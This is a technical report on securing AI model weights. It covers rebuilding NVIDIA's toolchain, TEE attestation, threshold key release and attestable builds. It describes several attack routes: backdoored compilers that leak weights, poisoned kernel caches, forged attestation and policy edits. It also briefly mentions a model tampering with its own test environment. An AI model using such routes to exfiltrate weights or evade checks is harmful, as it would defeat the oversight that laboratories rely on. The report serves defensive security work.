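Inspecting the binaries is possible but slow. Since CUDA 12.3, the user-space driver, the runtime and cuBLAS have come with obfuscated function names. These make it easier to exchange debugging information with NVIDIA, but an outsider can't tell from a function's name what it is supposed to do.

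A laboratory could also reduce its use of closed code. It can compile PyTorch without cuDNN and replace some calls to cuBLAS with kernels built from CUTLASS. This takes engineering time and may make the software slower, since NVIDIA tunes its libraries carefully for each generation of chips.

The GPU checks NVIDIA's signature on its firmware, and the laboratory can't install its own version. This satisfies the SL5 draft's requirement for manufacturer-signed firmware. The GSP firmware comes with the driver as a file, so laboratories can at least hash it and compare the hashes. Other firmware is already in the card's memory when the card arrives and is harder to inspect.

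### Why matching rebuilds still depend on NVIDIA

Suppose three rebuilders compile NCCL from the same source, each with the `ptxas` from CUDA 13.4. Comparing their hashes can expose one infected build machine, or one copy of `ptxas` that somebody altered after downloading it.

But if the official `ptxas` had a backdoor, all three rebuilders would get the same backdoored kernels. Such a kernel could hide bits of the weights in the least significant digits of its results, or give wrong answers for a certain input. NVIDIA is effectively the only builder for this part of the work, no matter how many signatures the rebuilders collect.

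Outsiders can't use Wheeler's diverse double-compiling here, because they don't have the source code of `ptxas`.

Another approach is to check the machine code that `ptxas` produces against the PTX it takes as input. PTX is readable, and NVIDIA's disassembler, `nvdisasm`, can convert the machine code into readable instructions. Since version 12.8 it can also output them as JSON, which other programs can easily process. An automated check could look for instructions that write to memory and trace each one back to the PTX.

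This would be useful but incomplete. `ptxas` reorders instructions and adds memory writes when it runs out of registers, the GPU's fastest storage, and the checker has to recognise these changes as harmless. `nvdisasm` is also a closed NVIDIA program, so a careful attacker who controlled both `ptxas` and `nvdisasm` could make `nvdisasm` hide the extra instructions. An independent disassembler would reduce this risk. Mesa, an open-source graphics project, has its own compiler for NVIDIA GPUs, which shows that outsiders can work out much of the instruction set.

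### Code that exists only after the program starts

Builders can compare only the files they have before a release. Some of the code that reads the weights doesn't exist yet at that point, because the machine generates it while the program runs:

- **Triton** compiles a kernel the first time a program calls it with a new combination of data types and settings. Triton produces PTX and passes it to `ptxas`.
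- **torch.compile**, a feature of PyTorch, analyses a Python program, writes new Triton or C++ code for it and compiles the result. The serving engine vLLM uses it by default.
- **The driver** contains a PTX compiler of its own. *CUDA Compilation* explains that CUDA compiles a program's device code at run time if the program has no machine code that fits the GPU.

The last case can happen by accident. By default, `nvcc` produces PTX and machine code for the oldest type of GPU that the toolkit supports. If the program runs on a newer GPU, the driver compiles the PTX. The rebuilders' hashes may all have matched, but none of the files they compared contains the instructions that process the weights.

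Hashing the generated code doesn't fully solve the problem. Triton can time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, a process called *autotuning*. Timings vary slightly, so two identical machines may choose different versions and get different hashes.

Cached kernels are another risk. Triton saves compiled kernels to disk so that it doesn't have to recompile them when the program restarts. It finds each kernel by a hash of the inputs that produced it, not of the machine code itself, so someone who can write to the cache directory could replace a kernel without altering any file from the release.

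Run-time compilation also conflicts with the SL5 draft's rule that accelerators must check a signature before executing code, because a newly generated kernel has no signature. The serving machine could sign its own kernels, but an intruder on that machine could then sign malicious ones.

### Compiling ahead of time

The alternative is to compile every kernel before the release, so that rebuilders can compare them like any other file. For ordinary CUDA code, this takes one setting:

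```
nvcc -c foo.cu -o foo.o -gencode=arch=compute_90,code=sm_90
```

The result contains machine code for NVIDIA's H100 and no PTX, so the driver has nothing to compile. As a precaution, the operator can set `CUDA_DISABLE_PTX_JIT=1`, which prevents the driver from compiling PTX in a program. A program without suitable machine code then stops with an error.

Triton has a tool for compiling kernels in advance, and PyTorch's AOTInductor does the same for whole models. The processing is cheap. A laboratory with 400 kernels, each needed in eight versions for different input sizes and for two types of GPU, would require 6,400 compilations. At 10 seconds each, they would take about 18 hours on one processor core, or 33 minutes on a machine with 32 cores. If that machine costs $2 an hour, each rebuilder would pay about $1.11.

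The larger drawback is reduced flexibility. Engineers have to decide in advance which input sizes and GPUs to support, and if a version is missing, the program fails or uses a slower kernel. AOTInductor also needs a complete description of the model's calculations, and some Python programs have to be changed to provide one. Autotuning has to happen earlier too. The laboratory can run it once on a test machine and give all rebuilders the same file of chosen settings. They can't derive this file from the source, but it is short enough to review and shouldn't contain code.

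These restrictions seem acceptable for serving a finished model, because the model and the GPUs rarely change and the same few kernels run billions of times. The restrictions are much harder to impose on researchers, who may rewrite a kernel several times a day. A laboratory could first apply them to the machines that serve its most valuable models, and allow run-time compilation only on systems that have no access to those models' weights.

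### Compiling CUDA with Clang

Clang, LLVM's open-source compiler for C and C++, can also compile CUDA code. It replaces `cudafe++` and `cicc`, so the source code of the tool that performs steps 2 and 3 is public, and builders can compile that tool themselves. Clang still passes its PTX to NVIDIA's `ptxas`, and the program still needs the CUDA runtime and driver.

This would remove some closed code, but it wouldn't guarantee identical output. Clang's developers have had to solve the same naming problem as NVIDIA. Reviewing a proposed naming method, *[Cuda] Use fallback method to mangle externalized decls if no CUID given*, Belevich (2022) worried that it would give different results each time. He called this a "moderately serious issue" and recalled that `nvcc`'s varying output had caused problems for his colleagues.

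The method's developer replied in LLVM's discussion that builds would be reproducible, because the names came from a file number, a device number and a line number. These stay the same in an unchanged source tree on one machine. But the file system normally assigns the file and device numbers, so the names would probably differ on a second builder's computer. Builders can avoid this difference by giving the compiler a fixed identifier for each source file.

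A more recent change to LLVM, corrected in July 2026, had the opposite effect. It could have given every CUDA module the same identifier, although the identifier is meant to tell modules apart (LLVM, 2026). Anyone could read the faulty LLVM code and propose a fix, whereas `nvcc` users can only file a report and wait. The user who posted the four-line example already had about five bug reports that had gone unanswered for more than two years.

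### AMD's ROCm

Most of ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, is open source, including the compiler, the runtime and the main mathematics libraries. AMD's GPU driver is part of the standard Linux kernel. ROCm's compiler, based on LLVM, translates GPU code to machine code itself, so it needs no closed assembler like `ptxas`. Two rebuilders could also compile the compiler from source first, as some Bitcoin Core builders do with Guix.

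Like NVIDIA's compiler, AMD's version of Clang has to generate unique names. *Reland "[HIP] Use original file path for CUID"* (yxsamliu, 2024), a change that reviewers approved in March 2025, bases the identifier for these names on the source file's path. Builders may therefore have to use the same directory to get matching binaries.

Some parts of AMD's system are still closed. The GPU's firmware comes as signed binaries and controls functions such as security, scheduling and power. AMD's AITER library of fast kernels for language models has also included some kernels only as compiled machine code. A laboratory that wants to rebuild everything above the firmware would have to replace those kernels.

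To switch to AMD chips, a laboratory that has spent years on CUDA has to buy different hardware, adapt its own kernels and test everything again. Better rebuilds alone would hardly justify that. But a laboratory that already uses AMD chips for other reasons could put its most sensitive models on them first.

### In-house accelerators

A company that designs its own AI chip can also write the compiler, driver and firmware. It then has the source code for all three, so two separate teams can each build them. Google can do this with its TPUs.

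The advantage belongs to the chip's owner. A laboratory that rents TPUs gets important parts of the software as binaries from Google, so it has to trust Google's binaries instead of Nvidia's. Even the owner depends on other companies, because chip designs usually include outside components, some with their own firmware. A separate manufacturer also makes the chip, and rebuilding the software can't reveal a change in the circuits.

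Designing a chip also takes years and a large specialist staff. Few companies would do it just to get source code, but those that do it to save money get the source code too. They should use it, because an in-house compiler that runs on one team's build server is as much a single point of failure as NVIDIA's.

### Source access by contract

The remaining option is to stay with NVIDIA and ask for the source. Companies do license compilers on such terms. Edison Design Group, for example, states that all its licensees receive source code. *EDG 6.6 Frontend* identifies the company's front end as the largest single part of `cicc`. A laboratory could therefore license the front end and read it, but it still couldn't rebuild `cicc` without NVIDIA's own changes and the LLVM-based half.

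NVIDIA would have to agree to that. Some vendors already show closed code to important customers. Microsoft's Government Security Program, for example, lets governments examine the source of products such as Windows under controlled conditions. But reading the source is not enough, so the contract would also need to let the laboratory, or an auditor using their own machine at NVIDIA's premises, compile the code with the original build environment and compare the result with NVIDIA's release.

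`ptxas` should come first because almost every NVIDIA kernel, including those from Clang and Triton, passes through it or the related compiler in the driver. The user-space driver would be next, since it runs in the same process as the program that loads the weights. For firmware, the auditor could compile the unsigned version, attach NVIDIA's existing signature and compare the result with the official file, as Bitcoin Core's builders do for Windows. If part of the firmware is encrypted, NVIDIA would also have to provide a way to compare that part before encryption.

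Even then, each laboratory would depend on the compiler that NVIDIA uses to build `ptxas`, and on hardware it can't inspect. NVIDIA may also refuse, because its software is one of its main advantages over competitors, some of which are also its largest customers. Several laboratories could make the request easier to grant by appointing one auditor to see the source for all of them and publish only the hashes.

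## Confidential computing: giving keys only to code that was rebuilt

Even if five rebuilders agree on the hash of an inference server, the weights are no safer until something blocks any build with a different hash. `repro-threshold` does this when Debian installs a package, but an administrator with full control of the computer can switch it off. A laboratory can take that option away from the administrator by encrypting the weights and keeping the key elsewhere. The server then gets the key only after its hardware has shown a remote party which code it started.

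### What the hardware can show

A *trusted execution environment* (TEE), which many engineers call an enclave, is hardware-isolated memory where code runs shielded from the machine's operator. Intel's SGX isolates a single process, while Intel's newer TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP isolate a whole virtual machine, including its operating system. Software outside the TEE, even the host's operating system, can read the TEE's memory only in encrypted form. NVIDIA's H100 has a similar mode for GPU work.

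*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes the two kinds of secret that confidential computing relies on. The chip makes a new memory-encryption key each time a trusted execution environment (TEE) starts and destroys it when the TEE stops. The manufacturer also burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a signing key from them. The manufacturer publishes certificates for the signing keys, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip.

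The signing key makes *remote attestation* possible:

1. As the TEE starts, the hardware or its firmware hashes the code it loads. The result is the *measurement*.
2. The code inside generates a pair of keys and keeps the private one in protected memory.
3. A distant party sends a random number.
4. The chip signs a report that contains the measurement, the public key and the random number.
5. The distant party checks the signature and the number, and compares the measurement with the one it expects. If everything is in order, it encrypts its secret to the public key.

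The random number stops the operator from presenting an old report, and the public key stops them from presenting a report from an honest machine and then receiving the secret on a different machine.

A virtual machine loads several layers in turn: firmware, kernel, configuration, programs. The hardware can combine them in one register by updating it for each layer *c*:

*m*ₙₑw = H(*m*ₒₗd ‖ H(*c*))

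H is the hash function, and ‖ joins the two values end to end. Changing any layer, or the order of the layers, changes the final value.

The hardware takes an ordinary launch measurement only once, when the code starts. Later tampering doesn't change it, although Trask and colleagues speculate that if a model tampered with its own test environment, the hash would stop matching and the machine would halt at once. Intel TDX has four registers that software can update after launch, but an intruder who controls that software can keep it from recording the intrusion. Someone who exploits a bug in a running inference server can therefore read the weights while the report still shows the approved measurement. The launch measurement also omits GPU kernels that the server compiles after it starts.

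### A measurement without source code

Suppose a company announces that its servers should report the measurement `7c1e…`, and they all do. Customers then know that every server started the same software, which rules out a special version for one victim, but they don't know what the software does. If malware like SUNSPOT had infected the company's build machine, the company would have published the measurement of the backdoored image, and attestation would confirm that every server was running it.

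To link a TEE's measurement to source code, a rebuilder compiles the image from that code and calculates the measurement the TEE would report for it. The calculation usually requires only a software tool.

The lowest layers are an exception, because Intel and AMD don't publish the source of their processors' microcode and security firmware. The attestation report includes their versions, so a remote party can reject old ones. Trask and colleagues point out that every user of the hardware gets the same firmware, so an operator can't use it to target one victim.

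### How many TEE projects outsiders could rebuild

Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, tested how often outsiders can make this link. They started with 232 projects from a public list of SGX software and 35 products from Microsoft's and Google's cloud marketplaces. They kept the 115 deployments that were still active, that ran in a TEE or contributed code to one, and that a customer could buy without first contacting the vendor.

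To test a deployment, the researchers needed its source code and a reference, meaning either a published measurement or a released binary from which to calculate one. Only 27 of the 115 deployments had both. Another 59 had source code but no reference, seven had a reference but no source code, and 22 had neither.

The researchers compiled 25 of the 27 without help. Seven gave the expected measurement from public instructions alone, and three more did after the developers supplied missing details, for a total of ten out of 115, or 8.7%.

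Of the other 105 projects, the 59 without a reference may still compile identically every time, but outsiders couldn't compare the result with what the servers run. The sample also includes a lot of research code. A project counted as active if it had a single change since January 2020, and 31 of the 115 were academic. None of the academic projects was reproducible, compared with 12% of the rest.

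Among the 84 non-academic projects, the build tool made a noticeable difference:

| Main build tool | Projects | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Nix, Bazel or Yocto | 7 | 3 |
| Ready-made Docker image | 9 | 2 |
| Dockerfile | 11 | 2 |
| Not specified | 57 | 3 |

Differences this large would be unlikely by chance (*p* = 0.012). But developers who choose Nix probably already care more about reproducibility, so switching tools may achieve less than the table suggests. The type of TEE had no statistically significant effect.

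### Why the others failed, and what developers replied

The researchers wrote to the developers of all 20 projects that they couldn't reproduce alone. According to their project-by-project table, nine teams replied, though the text of the paper gives a lower response rate. The replies explained these failures:

| Project | Cause | Result after the reply |
|---|---|---|
| CCF, Microsoft's framework for shared ledgers | The instructions left out the build directory, `/_w/CCF` | Match |
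| Gramine | The instructions named Ubuntu 22.04, but the release came from Debian 11 | Match |
| Marblerun | The developers hadn't published part of the build configuration | Match |
| MongoDB-SGX and Nginx-SGX | Each build creates a new certificate inside the measured image | No match possible |
| Secret Network, SGX version | The production image depends on a secret key | No match possible |
| Ternoa | The developers no longer knew all the dependencies | No match |
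| Safeheron Arweave and SGXSSE | A dependency was no longer available | Wouldn't compile |

Most of these faults are easy to avoid. MongoDB-SGX, for example, could create its certificate after the TEE starts, or receive one after attestation. Secret Network's problem is more serious because it promises confidential contracts on a blockchain. Users can read its source code, but they have to trust the developers' claim that the SGX servers run that code.

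Newer versions did better. CCF's and Secret Network's versions for AMD's SEV-SNP both matched without help. Secret Network's TDX version matched in only two of five registers, and its developers didn't explain why. Microsoft's Confidential Ledger service still uses the SGX version of CCF.

The remaining eleven teams did not reply, so the researchers investigated two projects themselves. Builds of MobileCoin, a payment network, produced the same measurement regardless of the time, directory or filesystem, but it never matched the published one. The build was deterministic, so the difference came from some unknown input. Rebuilders at the same company as the developers would have less trouble, because they can ask which inputs to use.

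Wilde and colleagues also interviewed 12 maintainers of SGX projects. Only one made reproducible builds a priority and held back releases that failed a reproducibility test, while eight gave them little or no priority. Seven took "reproducible" to mean that other people could repeat published results. One maintainer said that companies "know this is a problem, but they don't care about this". The maintainer who prioritized reproducible builds found that customers lost interest once they learned what verification involved, and were content with a checkbox.

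Making builds reproducible took modest effort for those who had done the work. One team assigned an employee for five to six weeks, and the maintainer with the strict release rule estimated that it took 5% to 10% of development effort over the years. Another participant considered reproducibility "virtually impossible" for TEEs that contain a whole virtual machine. The study's results count against this, since four of the 14 non-academic SEV-SNP deployments were reproducible, a higher share than for SGX.

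### Tinfoil: language models on GPUs

The company Tinfoil runs openly available language models for customers who don't want it to see their prompts. The inference server vLLM runs in a TEE with NVIDIA GPUs. Before sending a prompt, Tinfoil's client software checks the attestation and encrypts the prompt to a key inside the TEE.

Tinfoil publishes the source of its security-critical components, according to its *Backend infrastructure*. GitHub's servers build the image, calculate its expected measurement and record that measurement in a transparency log. As the TEE starts, it checks an attestation from each GPU and aborts if any GPU isn't in the protected mode.

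The weights are too large to load before the measurement, so Tinfoil uses a tool that downloads one exact revision of a model, packs it into a read-only disk image and builds a Merkle tree over it (Tinfoil, 2026). The root of the tree goes into the kernel's command line, which the hardware measures. Whenever the server reads a block of weights, the kernel checks that block against the root. Customers can therefore tell which model answers them. The method doesn't keep the weights secret, but public weights don't need to be. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* reports that Red Hat and Tinfoil are investigating how to load proprietary weights into attested TEEs.

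Tinfoil acknowledges that its log shows which binary GitHub built but doesn't by itself prove that the binary matches the source. It describes the image as byte-for-byte reproducible and leaves rebuilding to auditors, but doesn't name any who have done it. Tinfoil also isn't among the 27 projects that Wilde and colleagues tested.

Even a successful rebuild might verify less than it seems to. The image contains a reduced version of Ubuntu Linux, built from fixed inputs. If those inputs include packages that Ubuntu has already compiled, a rebuilder can confirm that Tinfoil assembled the right packages but still relies on Ubuntu for their contents. Similarly, the configuration file identifies the container with vLLM but doesn't verify its contents. NVIDIA's GPU firmware is closed, as is Tinfoil's billing and account software, though the company says this software receives no prompts.

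The software that routes prompts to the models looks up the latest release in Tinfoil's repository and accepts its measurement. Anyone able to publish a release there could introduce new code. That code would appear in the log, but perhaps only after it had read some prompts. Customers can instead name the exact release they trust, a feature Tinfoil still labels as beta.

Apple promised to release the software image of every production build of Private Cloud Compute, which runs AI requests from Apple devices (quoted in Willison, 2024). Devices send data only to servers running published software. But Apple released source code for only "certain key components" (Tsai, 2024), so researchers have to inspect machine code to look for a backdoor in the rest.

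### Google's pilot with secret weights

Trask and colleagues report a test closer to the problem a laboratory faces. In 2026, Google DeepMind loaded the proprietary weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite into a TEE with an H100 in Google's cloud. AVERI, an institute for AI verification and evaluation, supplied secret test prompts and scored the answers. The evaluators never received the weights, and the setup was meant to keep Google from seeing the prompts.

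In the paper's design, every layer above the chip's firmware comes from public source that anyone can rebuild. The pilot didn't reach this standard:

- Google publishes the source and expected measurements of the operating system, Confidential Space, but outsiders can't reproduce a build because it takes private signing keys as inputs.
- Some of the code that ran the model stayed proprietary, since replacing it would have taken too much engineering. AVERI knew this and accepted it.
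- Google's own services signed and checked the attestation report.

AVERI therefore had to trust Google more than the design intends. Google's weights were at less risk because they were on its own cloud. But an intruder in the system that builds Confidential Space could have added code to leak them, and no one outside Google could have detected that code by rebuilding the software.

The signing keys look like the easiest of these problems to fix. Bitcoin Core's builders compile an unsigned program and then attach a published signature, and Google could presumably let rebuilders do the same.

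### QuorumOS: two groups control the key

Turnkey, a company that manages cryptographic keys for other businesses, divides the release of its own keys among several people. Its system, QuorumOS, runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. Turnkey's *Manifest sets and share sets* describes two groups, each with its own threshold. The *manifest set* decides which code may run, and the *share set* holds the key in pieces.

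The pieces come from Shamir's secret sharing. With a threshold of two, the key can be pictured as the height where a straight line crosses the vertical axis. Each custodian gets one point on the line. Two points determine the line and therefore the key, but a single point is consistent with every possible key. For a threshold of three, a parabola replaces the line. The real calculation uses remainders after division by a large prime.

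Starting an application takes five steps, which Turnkey's *Verifiable Foundations* (2025) sets out:

1. A TEE starts with a general QuorumOS image, and Amazon's hardware measures it.
2. An operator sends it the application and a *manifest*, which lists the application's hash, its settings and the members of both groups. QuorumOS checks the hash and refuses to go on without enough signatures from the manifest set.
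3. QuorumOS generates a temporary pair of keys. It puts the public one in the attestation, along with a hash of the manifest.
4. Each custodian checks the attestation and encrypts their share to the temporary key.
5. Once enough shares arrive, QuorumOS reassembles the long-term key in protected memory and starts the application.

The source of QuorumOS is public, with instructions for rebuilding it and deriving the measurement. Its toolchain is built up from a program small enough to check by hand, much as Guix's is. Turnkey's internal procedure requires each member of the manifest set to rebuild the application before signing. These are Turnkey's own statements, and the rebuilders it describes are the people who approve its releases. The rebuild does not cover Amazon's hardware or the software that runs the enclaves.

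QuorumOS can count signatures from the manifest set, but it can't check whether the signers compiled the code themselves. Turnkey also offers the system to customers, in what it calls a private beta. Turnkey's guide tells approvers to inspect the hash and settings, but its worked example contains no rebuilding step.

Collecting shares by hand is also slow if a cloud provider replaces a machine at night, so a running TEE can pass the key to a new one after checking its attestation. Both TEEs must have the same manifest set and share set, but according to Turnkey's *QuorumOS*, they may run different versions of an application. Once the first copy is running, the manifest set therefore seems able to give the key to new code without asking the custodians. In Turnkey's example of an upgrade, two engineers approve the new version and no custodian takes part.

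QuorumOS on Nitro couldn't serve a large model as it stands, because a Nitro enclave's only connection is a local link to its host, which leaves it without direct access to a GPU. A laboratory could still use this design for a small service that holds the weight key, and run the model in a different kind of TEE.

### A weight key that needs three of five rebuilders

For example, a hypothetical laboratory keeps its weights encrypted on disk, and a key service running in its own TEE can decrypt them. Five rebuilders compile each version of the inference server: the laboratory's build team, its security team, two auditing firms and a government institute. The laboratory shares its private source code with them under contract, an arrangement that AWS also envisages for reproducible builds.

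Each rebuilder signs a rebuild statement that names the full hash of the source revision and the measurement it produced. When a server asks for the key, the service applies this rule:

```
release_key(report, statements):
    refuse unless the chip's signature and the random number are valid
    refuse unless the chip's firmware is recent enough
    refuse if report.measurement is on the revoked list
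    keep only unexpired statements for one reviewed source revision
    count the named rebuilders whose statement has this measurement
    refuse unless the count is at least 3
    encrypt the weight key to report.public_key
```

In a normal release, developers tag a reviewed revision in the evening, and the rebuilders compile it overnight. By morning, four of them have reported the measurement `a3f0…`. The operators start the new image on 200 servers, each server sends its attestation, and the key service releases the keys within seconds. The service keeps the rebuilders' statements, so a server that restarts the following week doesn't need new ones.

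Suppose malware on the build team's machine adds code that leaks weights. The build team's image now has the measurement `e91b…`, while the other four still get `a3f0…`. If the operators install the build team's image, the servers report a measurement with only one signature, and the key service withholds the key. The weights stay encrypted, and the mismatch points investigators to the build team's machine. The operators can install another rebuilder's copy and release on time.

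If the intruder controls three rebuilders, or a compiler that all five use, the servers get the key. If only three rebuilders are compromised, the results from the other two would reveal the attack, but perhaps too late. The laboratory could wait 24 hours after the third statement and block the release if any conflicting statement arrives in that time. One dishonest rebuilder could then hold up a release, which is tolerable for routine updates.

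The laboratory can still approve new versions if one or two rebuilders are offline. If three are offline, it can't, but versions it has already approved keep running and can restart. An outage of the key service is more serious, because servers that restart during it can't decrypt their weights. The laboratory should therefore run several copies of the service, which can pass the key among themselves as QuorumOS does.

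### An urgent patch

Suppose someone finds a vulnerability in the inference server at two in the morning, and developers have a reviewed fix ready within the hour. The on-call staff at the five rebuilders respond after 10 minutes, 25 minutes, 40 minutes, 3 hours and 9 hours. If each rebuilder has a private cache of compiled components and needs one hour to build, the third statement arrives after 1 hour and 40 minutes. If the rule required all five statements, the laboratory would wait ten hours.

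A cached build could preserve an old compromise, so these statements should expire after a day, which gives everyone time to recompile the patch from an empty cache.

Besides releasing the new version, the laboratory has to put the old measurement on the revoked list. That measurement still has its signatures, so an attacker who can start servers could otherwise load the old image, receive the key and exploit the hole. The laboratory also has to shut down the servers already running the old version, because they have the key in memory and won't request it again.

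The laboratory can revoke the old version immediately, which interrupts the service, or wait for the patch, which leaves the vulnerability open for another 1 hour and 40 minutes. A single security officer could safely have the power to revoke, since misusing it would stop the service without exposing the weights.

A developer whom Wilde and colleagues interviewed also pointed out that outsiders can't rebuild a security fix until they have its source, but publishing it right away shows attackers where the vulnerability is. Sharing the source privately with five rebuilders avoids most of this problem, but anyone else who wants to check the release has to wait until the laboratory has updated its servers.

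People will press the laboratory to accept a single signature in an emergency, but an attacker who controls one rebuilder could then stage an emergency. If the laboratory can't wait for three signed statements, it could run the patch with a less valuable model whose weights have a separate key.

### What the policy's editor can do

The key service enforces whatever policy it has, so control over the weights passes to anyone who can edit that policy:

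| Part of the policy | What its editor could do |
|---|---|
| The rebuilders' names and keys | Add three keys of their own and approve any image |
| The threshold | Lower it to one, then compromise one rebuilder |
| Accepted chips and firmware | Admit hardware with a known flaw |
| The revoked list | Restore a version with a security hole |
| Expiry times | Make emergency approvals permanent |
| The key service's own code | Install a service that applies no rule |

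An attacker with any of these powers might not need to tamper with a compiler. Some of the changes would also look routine, such as replacing the key of an auditing firm that has closed.

The entry for accepted chips matters even if nobody edits it, because a thief who gets the signing key of one accepted chip can run any software and forge a report that it has the approved measurement. The rebuilders' signatures on that measurement would be genuine, so the key service would accept them. The laboratory can reduce this risk by listing the individual chips it owns instead of accepting every genuine chip of a certain type.

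QuorumOS partly guards against policy changes. The manifest lists the members of both groups, and a running TEE won't pass its key to another TEE whose manifest lists different members. Anyone who changes the membership, including the manifest set itself, can therefore keep the key only if the custodians submit their shares again.

The laboratory could copy this by making the policy part of the key service's measured code. Every edit to the policy, apart from additions to the revoked list, would then be a new release of the key service. The old service would hand over the key only if four of the five existing rebuilders had signed the new release and three days had passed. The rule for edits has to be at least as strict as the rule for releases, or attackers will target the edits.

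The laboratory's management could still get around these controls, because an unencrypted copy of the weights may remain on the training machines or in a backup. Whoever controls that copy can take it or encrypt it under a new key with a weaker policy. To prevent this, the laboratory would also have to train inside TEEs and let the weights leave only in encrypted form. Its researchers' code, which may change several times a day, would then need three signatures too.

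## Attestable builds: hardware evidence in place of a second build

Some programs compile to a different file each time, and fixing that can take an engineer months. SolarWinds can't build its installer deterministically, and there is almost no public record of matching builds for PyTorch with CUDA. An *attestable build* doesn't need a matching second build. The program is compiled once inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), and the hardware signs a report of which source went in and which file came out.

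Ordinary provenance contains much the same information as a hardware attestation, but the build service signs it with its own key, so an intruder who controls the service can sign a false record. To falsify the record of an attestable build, the intruder would have to get past the hardware's protections.

### Recording the source before the build starts

*Attestable Builds* (Hugenroth, Lins et al., 2025) presents the most thoroughly tested design. The design's main difficulty is that compiling a project runs the project's own build scripts, which can execute arbitrary code. The attestation report covers only what the TEE loaded at the start, so a malicious script could take over the software inside and make it report the hash of different, harmless source code.

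The design deals with this by confining the build to a sandbox inside the TEE. A small recording program, the Enclave Client, runs outside the sandbox but still inside the TEE:

1. The host computer starts a new TEE from a public image that contains the Enclave Client and the compilers.
2. The Enclave Client starts the sandbox, which downloads the source code and build instructions.
3. Before any of the project's code runs, the sandbox sends the Git commit hash to the Enclave Client. The client accepts this hash only once, so the build can't replace it later.
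4. The build scripts run. From now on, the client treats everything in the sandbox as untrusted.
5. The sandbox sends the hash of the finished artifact.
6. The hardware signs a report that contains the measurement of the image, the source hash and the artifact hash.
7. The build publishes the artifact with this report, another copy goes into a transparency log, and the host destroys the TEE.

Accepting the artifact's hash from an untrusted sandbox is safe because users compare it with the hash of the file they received. A hostile build script can still produce a bad artifact, but the script is part of the source that the commit hash identifies, so a reviewer could find it.

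The commit hash doesn't cover files that the build downloads from elsewhere. If a script fetches the latest version of a library, the report is correct but contains nothing about that library. Projects can prevent this by listing the hash of every dependency in a *lock file* in the repository.

Hugenroth and colleagues argue that their design would have hindered both the SolarWinds and the XZ attacks. SUNSPOT swapped a source file on the SolarWinds build server. In an attestable build, malware on the host can't access the inside of the TEE, and malware in the image would change the measurement. In the XZ case, Debian could have required a release archive that came from an attestable build of the Git repository, which would have forced Jia Tan to commit the malicious script to the repository.

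The researchers also checked a model of their protocol with Tamarin, a program that searches for possible attacks. It found none, provided that users make all the required checks. The model assumes that the TEE works.

### What the prototype built, and how long it took

The prototype runs on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and works with GitHub Actions. A project typically has to change fewer than ten lines of its build configuration. Hugenroth and colleagues used it to compile five packages that Debian couldn't reproduce, including the text editor Neovim. They also compiled four other small programs, as well as the Linux kernel and the Clang compiler, all without changing any source code.

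The table gives the average time over three runs for the compilation step in an ordinary sandbox, in the TEE, and in the TEE with gVisor, a hardened sandbox that intercepts every request to the operating system.

| Program | No TEE | TEE | TEE with gVisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clang 18.1.3 | 54 min | 63 min | 79 min |
| Linux 6.8.0, compiled with GCC | 4 min 33 s | 4 min 39 s | 8 min 54 s |
| Neovim 0.11.0 | 3 min 5 s | 2 min 47 s | 5 min 12 s |
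| iPXE 1.21.1 | 53 s | 49 s | 3 min 16 s |
| XZ Utils 5.6.3 | 16 s | 15 s | 1 min 9 s |

Some programs compiled faster in the TEE, probably because it keeps all its files in memory. Building all eleven programs one after another took 1 hour 22 minutes without a TEE and 1 hour 34 minutes with one, an increase of 14%. With gVisor it took 2 hours 14 minutes, or 62% more.

Starting the TEE adds another 42 seconds on average. This hardly matters for Clang, but it is longer than the 12 seconds needed to configure and compile GNU Hello, a tiny demonstration program. A build service can avoid the delay by keeping a few TEEs running with no source loaded.

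gVisor adds overhead, but it provides protection where the design needs it most, because the Enclave Client's record is only as reliable as its isolation from the build scripts.

### Kettle: the hardware report as a signature

A newer system, Kettle, produces a more detailed record and works in virtual machines protected by AMD's SEV-SNP or Intel's TDX (Arko and Asad, 2026). Arko and Asad both work for Confidential, which runs AI models and agents in TEEs for its customers, so they have a commercial interest in people trusting this hardware.

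For each build, Kettle writes a provenance document in SLSA's standard format. It contains:

- the Git commit and a hash of the complete file tree;
- the hash of the lock file, and the name, version and hash of each dependency;
- the hashes of the compilers and build tools;
- the hash of every output file;
- details such as the type of TEE and the Kettle version, and a random number from whoever requested the build.

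Kettle also arranges the input hashes in a Merkle tree and records its root. A company can then prove to an auditor that a build used a certain library without revealing the others.

Software inside a TEE can fill in one 64-byte field of the attestation report. Kettle puts the SHA-256 hash of the provenance document in the first 32 bytes and the random number in the rest, and the chip signs the whole report. If anyone later changes the document, its hash no longer matches the one in the report. The chip's signature therefore also covers the provenance, and the build service has no signing key of its own that an intruder could steal.

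To check an artifact, a user verifies the chip's signature and the measurement, then checks that the document's hash matches the one in the report and that the artifact's hash matches the one in the document. The user doesn't need to compile anything or contact the build service.

Kettle doesn't yet have an inner sandbox, so the project's build scripts run in the same virtual machine as the program that writes the provenance document. A script that gained full control of the machine could falsify the document before the chip signed its hash. Arko and Asad plan to add a sandbox, but write that the cryptographic chain holds without it. The signature would still be valid, but it wouldn't show that the document was accurate.

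They also plan to restrict which system functions a build can use and to cut off its network access once the inputs have loaded. They report no build times, and their only example is a shortened provenance document for a Rust program.

### Hiding the source from the host

In Kettle's simpler mode, the operator of the host computer can read the source code. A company that wants to keep its source private can instead use remote attestation to check the virtual machine before sending anything, much as a key service does before it releases a weight key.

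Kettle adds one step to the usual procedure. The company supplies its random number when it requests the machine, and the host enters the number in a field that the chip includes in every report from that machine. This shows the company that the machine was started for this request. If the report passes the company's checks, the company sends the source over a connection that only this virtual machine can decrypt. Kettle then compiles the program and obtains a second report, which covers the provenance.

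A laboratory could use an attestable build to compile its private inference server on an auditing firm's hardware without letting the firm read the code. That would suit laboratories that refuse to share source code even under contract, but the firm would vouch for much less than if its staff had read the code.

Keeping source code secret requires more of the hardware than building it correctly does. Attackers can sometimes infer what happens inside a TEE from its timing or memory accesses. Such leaks matter to a company that uses Kettle's confidential mode, but Hugenroth and colleagues can ignore them because they don't try to keep the source secret.

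### Why the build image must be reproducible

To check a report, a user needs to know the measurement of a genuine Kettle machine. As with any TEE, a measurement that the company merely announced could belong to a backdoored image. Such an image could write false provenance for every program it compiled.

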